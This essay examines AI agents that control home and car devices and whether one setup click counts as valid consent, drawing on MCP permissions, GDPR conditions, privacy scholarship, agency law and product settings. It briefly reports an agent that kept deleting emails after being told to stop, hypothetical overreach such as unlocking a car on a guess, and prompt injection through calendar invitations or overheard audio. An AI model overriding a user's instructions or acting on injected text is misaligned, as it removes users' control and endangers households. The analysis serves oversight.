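# AI agents that control home and vehicle devices, and the limits of user consent

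## What AI agents do in homes and cars, and what consent to them involves

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal that a person has set. In homes and cars, those tools operate lights, thermostats, cameras, alarms, door locks, and the heater and doors of a parked car. Some households use an agent that comes with their home platform, the system that links their devices and controls access to them. Others connect an outside agent. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some American subscribers to Google Home have been able to do this since September 2026. Either way, the person usually gives permission once, during setup, and the agent works under that permission from then on. This is a problem because nobody knows at setup what the agent will do.

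### How an agent differs from a routine or a voice command

Most home automation runs on fixed rules. "Lights on at sunset" specifies a trigger and an action, so whoever wrote the rule knows everything it will do. A simple voice command like "turn on the kitchen light" is just as explicit. It names the device and the action, so the assistant only has to match the words to a switch. *Sasha* (2023), an early research project on language models in the home, contrasted these with requests like "make it cozy", which name no device. The model had to work out from the available devices what "cozy" might involve. It could produce creative plans, but recurring failures made them less useful.

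Some products sit in between, such as Google's, which lets people describe an automation in ordinary language and has its Gemini model draft it. The model chooses the steps once, and the household gets a rule it can inspect and keep or delete. An agent chooses the steps again each time, based on whatever it finds in the calendar, the sensor readings and the conversation at that moment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes such agents as autonomous and opaque: the agent decides which tools to use, the user cannot see the individual tool calls, and the relevant tools can change partway through a task.

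This freedom makes agents useful for vague requests, but it can also lead to mistakes. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) gives the example "Make the bedroom ready for sleep". One person wants dimmer lights, another cooler air, another less noise, and current systems struggle to infer which. An agent can also change devices that had nothing to do with the request, a failure that *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for home agents, checks for.

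### One request from start to finish

Suppose a parent tells an agent on a Thursday evening in January, "Get the house and car ready for tomorrow's trip." The agent checks the calendar and finds a 7:00 a.m. departure and a return on Sunday. It schedules the heating to drop to 14 degrees after the family leaves and the alarm to arm 15 minutes later. It sets the car to start warming at 6:40. It assumes the family will have bags to load, so it also considers unlocking the car at 6:45.

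The parent mentioned none of these steps. Some are close to the words and others rest on guesses.

| Step | Relation to the request | Other people it affects | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Inferred, though the agent could hardly do without it | Anyone whose name or plans appear there | Impossible once the text has reached an outside server |
| Lower the heating | A likely part of "get the house ready" | Anyone who stays at home | Easy, but the rooms take hours to warm up |
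| Arm the alarm | Inferred from the word "trip" | Anyone still inside, or a neighbour who feeds the cat | Easy to disarm; a false call-out has already happened |
| Warm the car | A likely part of "get the car ready" | Almost nobody | Easy; some energy is gone |
| Unlock the car | Inferred from a guess about luggage | Anyone with belongings in the car | One command locks it again; a theft in between is permanent |

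The calendar does not show that the eldest daughter is staying behind to revise for an exam. The agent's plan was sensible given the information it had, but it leaves her in a cold house with the alarm on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request. By that definition, only the parent is the agent's user. The daughter is an incidental user, a person affected by a device who did not install it or agree to its terms.

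One way to sort these steps is by the danger of the device. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) ranks home actions from ordinary queries through lighting and air conditioning, camera analysis and door locks up to high-risk alerts, and calls for stronger confirmation as the risk rises. That ranking works well for the car door but less well for heating, where the risk depends on the circumstances. Turning down a thermostat is routine in an empty house but a poor idea in January with someone upstairs, and the agent may not know whether anyone is home.

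The parent may not have meant the agent to take this step at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended, and make it clearer which actions people can reverse. Their participants were supervising changes to files and commands on computers, so the study provides little direct evidence about families, but the distinction between permission and intent still applies. Months ago, the parent may well have allowed the agent to unlock the car without ever meaning it to do so on a dark street before breakfast. If so, the unlocking is overreach, which means an action that goes beyond the task the user gave the agent.

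### How a command reaches a device

The parent's command passes through several pieces of software, often run by different companies, before it reaches the car door. A command goes from the user to the agent, then through an interface to the home platform or the carmaker's server, and then to the device. A common interface is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call the tools a service offers. Each request, such as "set thermostat to 18 degrees", is a tool call.

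MCP divides the work among three components. The host is the application the person uses, such as a chat program. It runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and the servers provide the tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and for the user's authorisation decisions. It also keeps the full conversation with the host, so that a server receives only the context it needs. This protects privacy, but it also means that a home platform receives an instruction to arm the alarm without the sentence that led to it, so the platform cannot check whether the instruction follows from that sentence.

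Since its first version, the Model Context Protocol (2024) has described tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them by itself, and has recommended that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. The current specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) write in *Options, Not Clicks* that the protocol also has no mechanism for tying consent to particular values or for revoking it. A parent who agrees to "change the thermostat", expecting a change of two degrees, has no standard way to limit the consent to that amount. Whether such a limit exists depends on the host and the platform.

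Home Assistant, a home platform that many enthusiasts run on their own hardware, is one example. Its *Model Context Protocol* guide describes a setup in which the platform acts as the MCP server. The parent pastes the platform's address into Claude, logs in to Home Assistant and approves the connection. Claude then reaches the house from the cloud, even if the parent is using the desktop program at home, so the platform has to be accessible from the internet. Claude asks for permission before it calls a tool.

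An agent's commands to a car go through the manufacturer before reaching the vehicle. Tesla, for example, requires outside developers to request the owner's authorisation, send the owner a pairing request for the vehicle, and pass commands through intermediary software that uses Tesla's command protocol.

After the login, the agent holds an access token, a string of characters that stands in for the owner's password. The agent's software attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it. A token has a scope, which is the set of devices, actions, data and times that a permission covers, although many tokens express only part of that. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, which are optional, a server must reject an expired token and should refuse a request that exceeds the token's scope, listing the scopes the request would need. The software can then ask for those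 scopes. The owner does not always have to log in again when a token expires. Tesla, for example, offers a scope that lets an app renew its access.

Scopes can be much coarser than the choices people care about. Smartcar, which gives apps a common way to connect to different makes of car, has separate permissions for climate, navigation, security and the boot. It lists all four as corresponding to one Tesla permission, "Vehicle Commands". In the running example, the permission a parent grants so that the agent can warm the car also covers the locks.

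The parent can't fix this by telling the agent to be careful, either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A plain-language instruction influences the model but does not change what the token allows.

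Other people can also influence the model through prompt injection, in which they plant text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The calendar in the example is an obvious target because outsiders can send invitations, and researchers have used calendar invitations to make an assistant operate devices in a home. *PromptShield Home* (2026) extends the idea to sights and sounds in the room. An agent with cameras and microphones may mistake something it sees or hears, such as television dialogue, for a command from its user. In all these cases the token is genuine and the server receives a properly authorised request.

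### What makes consent valid

The most developed account of valid consent comes from data protection law. EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, lists the conditions under the General Data Protection Regulation:

- **Freely given.** The person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. A photo-editing app, in the guide's example, may not make editing conditional on location tracking that editing does not need.
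- **Specific.** Separate purposes need separate consents, and a purpose such as "improving user experience" is too vague to count.
- **Informed.** Before agreeing, the person learns who will process the data, which data, for what purpose, and that withdrawal is possible.
- **Unambiguous.** The person does something that clearly signifies agreement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not qualify.

The person must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and the organisation must then stop the processing that relied on it. If any element is missing, the consent is invalid, even if the person clicked through several screens to give it.

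These conditions govern personal data. They do not settle whether an agent may turn off someone's heating, and no checklist of comparable standing does, but they can be applied by analogy. The parent's click during setup was unambiguous but hardly specific, because "control my devices" covers both warming the car and unlocking it. The parent was also informed only about kinds of action, since Friday's steps did not exist yet. The daughter did not consent at all.

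### Consent to data collection and consent to action

Two kinds of consent often appear together on a setup screen. Consent to data collection lets the agent, the platform or the carmaker obtain and use information, such as a calendar entry, the indoor temperature or the car's position. Consent to action lets the agent change something. The MCP specification covers both when it requires users to consent to "all data access and operations", and it has separate rules for exposing data to a server and for invoking a tool.

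A user can give an agent permission to read data without permission to control devices, or the reverse. Home Assistant has a read-only setting that lets an agent see the state of the home but change nothing. Conversely, someone who asks for a warm car has not thereby agreed to let an app keep a history of when the family leaves home. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats a request for a task as implicit consent to collect only the data needed to complete it. This is a reasonable default, but in practice the agent or its maker decides what data the task needs.

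The two also produce one another. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* has a separate category for the record an agent generates by acting on a person's behalf, such as which other agents it contacted and when. After the trip request, that record would show the heating down and the alarm set from Friday until Sunday. Anyone who saw it could infer that the house was empty, even though nothing the parent typed was especially sensitive. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, gives a similar case in which deliveries scheduled by a pet-care assistant reveal that nobody is home.

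It also matters who receives the data. Cars and home devices already send their makers data about their state, location and use (telemetry). An agent from another company adds another recipient with its own terms. Tesla's *Managing Access With Third-Party Apps* tells owners that if they let an app see their car's location, the app receives it directly and they are dealing with that app, not Tesla.

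### Four moments of control

A person can control an agent when granting it access, when setting its scope, when it is about to act, and when taking its access away.

Granting happens when the parent logs in and the platform issues a token. Tesla's *Third-Party Tokens* describes the usual sequence, in which the app sends the owner to Tesla's login page with a list of the scopes it wants, and the resulting token covers those the owner granted. The parent is freest to refuse at this stage but knows the least about what the agent will later do.

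Users can scope a permission by limiting it to certain devices or times. Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* describes how the person managing a home can allow or block an app's access to whole types of device, and can choose individual devices where the type is sensitive. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* describes HearthNet, a system in which an agent may act only while it holds a time-limited authorisation, and the system rejects late commands. For the trip, the agent could have access to the car only from 6:30 to 7:30 on Friday. Users can also write standing rules, which set "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for a class of actions. A user might always allow heating changes, have the agent ask about the alarm, and never let it unlock the car. A fixed limit is a prohibition set by the platform, the maker or the law that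 the user's permission cannot lift. For example, Google does not let outside agents unlock doors.

At run time, each action requires a decision about whether it should go ahead. Under per-action approval, the user allows or denies each action before it happens. Under automated review, a model decides whether to allow the action, refer it to the user or block it. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark for spoken commands in cars, distinguishes seven outcomes: carry out the command, refuse it, ask what the speaker meant, require confirmation, leave the matter to manual control, trigger an emergency response, or make no tool call. It recommends placing independent permission checks between the model's decision and the vehicle. This is a form of deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary program code, rather than a model's judgement, checks each action against the rules.

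Asking the parent to approve every action could produce five prompts for the trip alone, and people give permission requests less attention as the number grows, an effect known as consent fatigue. A prompt about the car door at 6:45 may also come while the parent is in the shower or looking for a child's shoes, so the system needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

Revocation withdraws a permission so that the agent can't use it again, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the parent disconnects the agent at 6:50, the server should reject its next command, but the calendar entry stays wherever the agent sent it, and the car stays unlocked until somebody locks it.

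## Arguments about whether consent can authorise an agent's actions

When the parent approved the connection during setup, the server issued a genuine token, and the agent stayed within its permissions on Friday morning. Whether that one click also made it acceptable for the agent to unlock a car on a dark street is a moral and legal question. Philosophers developed much of the theory of consent for medicine, and lawyers have debated it for years in relation to personal data. Neither group was considering home devices, and some of their arguments apply to AI agents better than others.

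### The case for consent

Consent makes some acts permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. The philosopher Heidi Hurd called this effect "moral magic" and gave the example that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Solove (2024) borrows the phrase in *Murky Consent*, a critique of privacy law, but accepts that genuine consent has this power. Likewise, turning down your heating over the internet interferes with your property if a stranger does it, but not if an agent does it at your request. Hardly anything an agent does in a house would be acceptable without somebody's permission.

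People also want different things from the same devices. A wheelchair user may depend on a front door that opens remotely, while the family next door would never allow it. Medicine had a similar argument in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the doctrine displaced an ethos of "doctor knows best" and put patients in charge of their own care. A platform that decided for every household which actions were good for it would partly revive that ethos. Even Solove, who thinks most privacy consent is fictitious, wants to leave people room to choose, for example to trade their location for a discount.

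Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) gives three conditions for an autonomous action: the person acts intentionally, understands what they are doing, and is free from control by others. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and the theory requires each to be substantial but not complete. Informed consent in the full sense is an autonomous authorisation that meets these conditions. The book also describes a second sense, in which consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signed form, even if the patient who signed it understood almost nothing.

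The parent's click satisfied the rules, but whether it was an autonomous authorisation depends on what the parent took it to cover. A parent who was thinking of warm seats did not authorise the unlocking, while one who understood and wanted the agent to use its own judgement about everything the car can do arguably did. A patient going into surgery cannot list the steps and often lets the surgeon deal with whatever turns up. We still count that as consent because the patient knows roughly what surgeons do and how badly it could go. So being unable to list Friday's actions in advance does not by itself invalidate the parent's consent. The parent only has to understand the range of things the agent might do, but a screen that says "control my devices" probably isn't enough to convey that.

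### The case against relying on it

The best-known critique comes from privacy law. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, objects to a legal approach that gives people rights over their data and then leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of every use. Together with *Murky Consent*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent legitimises a use of data only if the person understood it and chose it freely.
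2. Most people do not read the terms, and simpler terms do not solve the problem.
3. People who do read them cannot judge the risk, because it depends on later uses that nobody can describe yet.
4. Someone who could make one such decision well still could not make all of them.
5. So most privacy consent is a fiction, and the law should not treat it as full permission.

For the second premise, Solove cites an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, who showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity. Simplifying the notices had essentially no effect on people's understanding or their willingness to disclose information. In a Pew survey, 52% of respondents wrongly thought that a privacy policy guarantees that the company keeps their information confidential. Longer notices could correct such misconceptions, but fewer people would read them.

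Expertise does not help much with the third premise. Solove says that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he does not know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell or a home assistant. He would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine its algorithms, then do the same for the next company. He also quotes Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that a notice with all the necessary detail "would overwhelm even savvy users because the practices themselves are volatile and indeterminate".

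The fourth premise has a famous number attached to it. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the policy of every website they visited in a year. They took the policies of the 75 most popular sites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* gives the remaining figures:

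- About 2,500 words per policy, at 250 words a minute, takes 10 minutes.
- Ten minutes for each of 1,462 websites comes to about 244 hours a year.
- Spread over 365 days, that is 40 minutes a day.

Solove cites a lower figure from the same paper, about 201 hours. Both figures estimate how long it would take to read every policy, extrapolating from popular sites to all the others, and hardly anyone has ever tried to do so. Cranor, who studies privacy policies, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she does not spend 244 hours a year on them. The calculation makes it unreasonable to blame people for not reading the policies, but it doesn't measure how much they would understand if they did.

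One way to reduce the burden of repeated consent requests is to make each consent cover more. Solove gives the example of an American law that required separate consent each time a company disclosed which video someone had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watched for up to two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people would reveal films they would have kept private if asked about each one. A household that consents once, when it connects an agent, similarly gives up the chance to refuse individual actions.

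Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, challenges the first premise. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. Describing a flow means naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Consent is one possible term among several. A family needs no consent form to tell a neighbour that they are away until Sunday so that she can feed the cat. If the same fact reaches a company that sells burglar alarms, the flow breaks the norm, and clicking "agree" on a setup screen does not obviously make it appropriate.

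The theory concerns information, so it applies directly to the calendar and the agent's records. Households have comparable norms for action, such as not turning the heating off while someone is upstairs. But families rarely write these norms down, and the norms differ from house to house, so they are a poor basis for a platform's rules.

### From data to physical action

Solove limits the argument to privacy because consent works differently in different contexts. Some of the argument is weaker for home and vehicle devices, because people can understand why an unlocked car might matter without technical knowledge. They also notice mistakes sooner. A family that comes home to a cold living room can see that its agent got the heating wrong, whereas a person may never find out that their location data passed through five companies.

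The reading problem is also smaller for a household. By 2018 the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words, according to a count that Solove cites. At 250 words a minute, each takes about 16 minutes to read, so a household that deals with fifteen companies for its devices, its car and its agent could read all their policies in about four hours. But none of those policies would mention a specific action such as unlocking the car at 6:45.

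In a home, the number of consent questions grows with the number of actions. If an agent handled three requests a day and asked five questions about each, the household would face almost 5,500 questions a year. At ten seconds each, they would take about 15 hours to answer, far less than McDonald and Cranor's total. Attention is scarcer than time here, and experiments on approval rates have tried to measure how quickly people stop paying attention.

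Other arguments are stronger when applied to agents. The third premise is that nobody can foresee what a company will later do with data, and with an agent, nobody can foresee the act itself either. The surgical comparison helps only where the range of possible actions is narrow enough for the user to understand. "Adjust the heating between 14 and 21 degrees" meets that test, even though the user cannot predict the exact settings. A Tesla permission that covers both the climate control and the locks does not, because its worst outcome is unrelated to the reason most people grant it.

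A parent's consent cannot waive the rights of a neighbour who never agreed. Within a family this is less clear-cut, because parents set the thermostat for everyone and are not usually expected to get each child's agreement. An agent acting for the parent could plausibly exercise the same authority, but only to decide for the daughter with her situation in view, and the parent would not have deliberately left her in a cold house. Guests, tenants and former partners are incidental users in a still weaker position, and the account holder's consent does less to justify what happens to them.

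Some actions, like unlocking the car, can do permanent harm the first time an agent takes them. Vague permission is tolerable because the user can withdraw it after seeing what the agent does, but for these actions, withdrawal may come too late. Permission for them therefore needs to be specific beforehand.

Unlike a cookie banner, an agent may need an answer while the user is asleep or driving. A question on the dashboard at motorway speed is a hazard, and someone half awake at 3 a.m. can hardly be said to understand what they are agreeing to. Waiting for a better time is fine when the task is unlocking a car, but worse when a pipe has frozen. Asking for consent at the moment of action, rather than relying on vague consent given at setup, therefore fails in some of the cases where an agent would be most useful.

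### Delegating to a person and to an AI agent

Someone could object that this argument would also invalidate the permissions people ordinarily give each other. People give their keys to house-sitters, cleaners and parking attendants without listing what each may do. If the parent had told a house-sitter to get the house and car ready, we would not call the permission meaningless because it was vague.

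Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with such vagueness. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent "reasonably understands" to be needed for the task. The agent also owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person who gives the task, and must act for the principal's benefit. Because of that duty, the principal does not have to spell out every permitted and forbidden act. For example, a house-sitter may buy a new fuse without asking, but may not rent out the spare room and keep the money.

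The law accepts broad consent between people but imposes duties on the agent, and it is unclear whether those duties exist when the agent is software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes loyalty as a response to the constant risk that agents will exploit their position. A language model does not profit from doing so, but the company that provides it can. That company might steer a household towards a partner's electricity tariff, or keep a detailed record of when the family is out. A duty of loyalty would therefore have to bind the provider, and a user who clicks through a standard contract cannot negotiate for one.

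The second gap is liability. Legal remedies give human agents a reason to keep these duties, but a court cannot fine a model. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents owe a duty of care, and that the law also has to settle when a principal is liable for harm the agent does to third parties. If someone steals a neighbour's bag from the unlocked car, the neighbour has to seek compensation from the parent, the provider of the agent, the maker of the car, or some combination of them.

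The analogy to agency law could work against users. Principals sometimes have to pay for what their agents do, and they must indemnify agents who acted within their authority. If a court treated the provider as the parent's agent in the ordinary sense, the parent could have to cover the provider's costs for an action the parent never imagined. These rules developed for principals who choose and supervise their agents, but the parent can do little to choose or supervise a model that changes every few months.

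A house-sitter also shares the household's understanding of the task. She hears footsteps upstairs, remembers that the eldest child has exams, and knows that "get the car ready" probably doesn't mean leaving it open in the street. If in doubt, she phones. Implied authority depends on this background because its legal scope is set by what an agent reasonably understands. An AI agent may know very little about a particular household, even if it knows a great deal about households in general. Better models and more sensors should narrow this gap, with some loss of privacy. They will not narrow the other two gaps, in loyalty and liability, because making an agent more capable doesn't make it owe more loyalty or make it easier to sue.

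Researchers can at least test whether an agent behaves as a dutiful human would. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, turns five duties from agency law into events that software can check in a log:

- **Loyalty:** the agent never commits the person to terms worse than their limit.
- **Obedience:** it takes binding steps only within its authority, and asks before exceeding it.
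- **Confidentiality:** it does not reveal sensitive facts or the person's limit.
- **Candour:** it makes no false factual claims on the person's behalf.
- **Diligence:** it pursues the remedies available when the other side stonewalls.

The benchmark also records how often the agent reaches an agreement, but does not count this as evidence that it fulfilled any duty. The same caution makes sense at home, where an agent could complete the whole trip request and still exceed its authority when operating the car door. Good results on such a test would make broad delegation more reasonable, but would not compensate anyone when the agent fails.

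### Improving, narrowing or replacing consent

People who accept most of these criticisms still disagree about what to do, and some want to improve consent. In an invited response to *Murky Consent*, law professor Elvy (2024) discusses consent's limits and then how to make it more meaningful. For agents, this could mean separate permissions for heating and locks, limits on temperatures and times, and a plain explanation of the worst an agent could do with each permission. Solove considers such repairs futile for data, partly because more specific permissions give people more choices to make. One study he cites found that people who faced more privacy options felt worse about the experience and regretted their choices more. This objection is weaker for home and vehicle devices, because almost anyone can tell "warm the car" from "unlock the car".

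Solove proposes treating a click as "murky consent", which gives only a "very restricted and weak license" that regulators can overturn. When American regulators pursued General Motors over its sale of driving data, they likewise did not treat agreement on an enrolment screen as conclusive. Applied to agents, Solove's idea would let permission given at setup cover actions that users expect and can easily undo. Providers would need a firmer basis for other actions.

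Lawmakers can also limit how often users are asked for consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing cookie banners in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the Commission's aim to "limit consent fatigue". Users could answer with one click and save their preferences centrally in the browser, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Websites would have to respect those preferences and, after a refusal, wait six months before asking again.

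The central setting may not survive. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position without it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council struck out both the article that would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR and the one on browser signals. It kept consent as the general rule, with six exempt purposes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, lists them:

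- transmitting a message
- providing a service the user has requested
- a site's own anonymous audience statistics
- audience measurement for media services
- technical security
- measuring advertising that relates only to the page on display

The Council's version also requires a one-click refusal and cuts the wait to four months. Germany, which wanted three months, voted against the position along with Austria and Estonia (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). None of this is law. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Member states would have another 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law.

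The proposal governs access to data on devices, not whether an agent may open a door, but its methods have counterparts in the home. A browser setting resembles a standing rule, and a waiting period would stop an agent from asking every morning for permission to control the locks until somebody gives in. Exemptions are harder to transfer. The Council could exempt security or audience statistics because knowing the purpose helps a good deal in judging the risk. Knowing that an agent will control the heating helps much less, because the risk depends on who is at home. Solove similarly doubts automated preferences because whether to share data depends on circumstances that a general setting cannot capture.

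The remaining option is to replace consent in part with rules that apply whatever the user agreed to. Some would be fixed limits, like Google's ban on outside agents unlocking doors, and others would be duties on providers. Solove proposes that companies relying on murky consent should have duties to obtain it appropriately, not thwart people's reasonable expectations, be loyal, and avoid unreasonable risk. The last duty would matter most in the running example, because a provider whose agent unlocks cars in the dark on a guess about luggage could not defend itself by showing that the parent had clicked to agree.

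Fixed limits can also make the remaining consent more meaningful. If no agent can open the door, the parent has fewer outcomes to imagine at setup and a better chance of understanding the permission. But the wheelchair user can no longer ask an agent to open the door, and a platform could use such limits to keep rival agents weaker than its own. Solove rejects replacing privacy consent with regulation across the board because it would control people too much and no legislature could foresee every situation. A platform could instead stop agents from opening the lock by default and let the user lift the block through a separate, deliberate permission. This would help the wheelchair user, but it would not protect people who approve the permission without reading it.

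## How current products grant and limit an agent's access

Home platforms combine fixed limits with permissions that users set. Their setup guides and help pages describe the choices a household gets, but not which choices people make or how well they understand them. The apps people use to talk to an agent have their own permission settings, so a single command may have to pass two sets of rules written by different companies.

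### Google Home

Google announced Home MCP, its server for outside agents, on 16 September 2026. Google named its own Antigravity, Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw as agents that can connect (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*). Any other agent that can call MCP tools may also connect.

Few households can use Google Home's MCP integration so far. On the day of the announcement, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* that Premium Advanced subscribers would get an early version "in the coming weeks". Two days later, Constantin described early access as open to those subscribers, who pay $20 a month, but only in the United States and in English.

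The setup consists of jobs that usually fall to a software developer:

1. Create a project in Google Cloud, Google's service for developers, and enable the Home API, the interface through which software reaches the devices.
2. Configure a consent screen, the page that asks an account holder to approve a program's access.
3. Obtain a client ID and a secret, which identify the agent's software to Google.
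4. Enter the address to which Google should return the user after login, which depends on the agent.
5. Publish the resulting app.

Normally a developer configures the consent screen and a user reads it. Here the parent would do both, and would probably learn little from a page they had just filled in. Google suggests having the agent configure the screen instead. A parent who does this lets the agent set up its own permission, and may never look at the individual settings. The prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a pre-release test server when Constantin wrote about it.

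Once connected, the agent can access every device in the home, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, along with their event history. Google's early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras, count the week's loads of laundry, announce through a speaker that a long task had finished, and build a dashboard to replace the Google Home app's screens. A parent can also ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips.

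That history could have prevented the worst mistake in the running example. If the agent had checked it on Friday morning, it might have noticed that someone was still upstairs, so anyone who wants a careful agent has a reason to let it see more. But checking the history means going through a record of the children's movements, and the company that runs the agent may receive whatever the agent looks at.

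Constantin reports only one blocked action, unlocking doors. For other actions, Google's developer guide warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. That warning is too general to help a parent tell a risky connection from a safe one. The block on unlocking doors works regardless of what the parent understood, but it would have changed nothing on Friday, because the agent's doubtful steps involved the heating, the alarm and the doors of a car.

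Google's permissions for third-party apps are older than Home MCP and more fine-grained. They let people grant access by type of device and choose individual locks and other sensitive devices. But a person linking an app can also skip these choices and tap "Allow", which shares every device type the app has registered for.

If the user taps "Allow" and changes nothing, the app also gets access to any device of the same types that the household adds later. For sensitive types, such as locks, this happens only if the user has shared every device of that type they already have. Suppose a family has smart locks on the front door and the garage and shares both with an app. If they add a lock to a home office a year later, the app can access it immediately. If they had withheld the garage lock, they would have had to approve the office lock separately. Google explains this rule on its help page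 and adds that automatic access returns only when the family shares every lock.

Applying an existing permission to new devices saves people from repeating the setup for each light bulb. That convenience is a poor reason to do the same for locks. If a family lets an agent control two locks and later installs a third, their only consent for the third is the earlier decision about the other two, which they have probably forgotten making.

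Linked apps can also create, schedule and delete automations for the devices they can access. The Google Home app lists these automations with the name of the app that created each one, so someone in the household can find out why the hall light comes on at six. When an agent instead controls devices through individual tool calls, there is no saved automation to inspect.

Google also has its own assistant, Ask Home, in the Google Home app. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* says people can use it to control devices, check the home's status and history, search camera footage and create automations, and can ask it to remember their preferences. Its access is similar to an outside agent's, but the household deals with one company instead of two and does not have to create a cloud project. Google is introducing it in six countries, including the United Kingdom and Australia, so more people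 will probably encounter a home agent this way than through Home MCP.

### Home Assistant and SmartThings

Home Assistant groups the tools it offers to agents into sets. One set, "Device control", gives an agent the same tools as the platform's voice assistant, and these work only on devices the user has put on a list of exposed devices. Another set, "Home Assistant", lets an agent read every device, log and history, and perform any action.

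By default an agent gets all the sets, including any that later add-ons supply. A user who keeps the default therefore grants the widest permission available, and that permission can grow without the user making another decision.

A user can narrow an agent's access by turning off the default and selecting only Device control, or by switching on the read-only setting. Choosing which devices to expose is also a simple and effective limit. If the parent had exposed the heating but not the alarm, an agent restricted to Device control could not have armed the alarm, whatever it inferred from the word "trip".

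But these settings apply only to the platform's main address for agents. Each set of tools also has its own address, which the settings don't affect and which is never read-only. Someone who switches on read-only access and then pastes the Device control address into a second agent lets that agent make changes. The documentation explains this, but it is an easy mistake to make.

Home Assistant requires an administrator account for every address that gives an agent full access. This prevents household members with ordinary accounts from connecting such an agent. It also means that an agent with full access works under the most powerful login in the house.

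An owner may want an agent to reach everything so that it can sort out a cluttered system. Years of adding gadgets can leave a home full of abandoned entries, duplicate connections and broken automations. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) describes connecting Claude to fix these problems and being delighted with the result. An agent limited to the devices already exposed to the voice assistant could hardly have looked for forgotten ones. The account explains the demand for broad access, but it is one enthusiast's experience and does not show how often such access goes wrong. Finding the faults needs only read access, so an owner could keep the agent read-only during the search and allow changes for an afternoon after seeing the list.

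Samsung seems to be preparing something similar for SmartThings. In *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) report finding references to an "Agentic Home" in the app's code in November 2026. The features are unfinished, and Samsung may never release them. According to the code, users could ask questions about the home, receive suggestions for automations based on their habits, and state a goal in a sentence, such as cutting the electricity bill "a bit".

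A goal like that is a much looser instruction than the parent's "Get the house and car ready," which at least names the car and a day. Saving electricity could involve any appliance at any hour for months. Mehta and AssembleDebug expect the app to recommend changes that serve a goal. If users accept or reject each recommendation, they still make the decision, as they do when Gemini drafts an automation for Google Home.

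The code also refers to a connection with OpenAI's Codex and to a message assuring users that only a summary of the home's records leaves the phone. Consent here covers only data collection. The published fragments do not show which devices an outside agent could operate, or whether it would have to ask for permission.

### Why cars need a different division

Google and Home Assistant both divide permissions mainly by device. This works when each device does roughly one thing. For example, a user can stop an agent from misusing the alarm by withholding access to it. But a car has a heater, locks, a boot, a navigation system and a continuous record of where it has been. A single permission for the whole car therefore gives the user almost no control over what the agent can do, and a useful permission has to separate these functions.

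Tesla's permissions only partly limit an agent's access, since the permission that lets an agent warm the car also covers the locks. The pairing request does not narrow that access. It comes before the agent has proposed any action, and confirms only that the owner wants this app connected to this car. An owner who wants the agent only to warm the seats must refuse the connection or let the agent control the locks too, unless other software imposes a limit.

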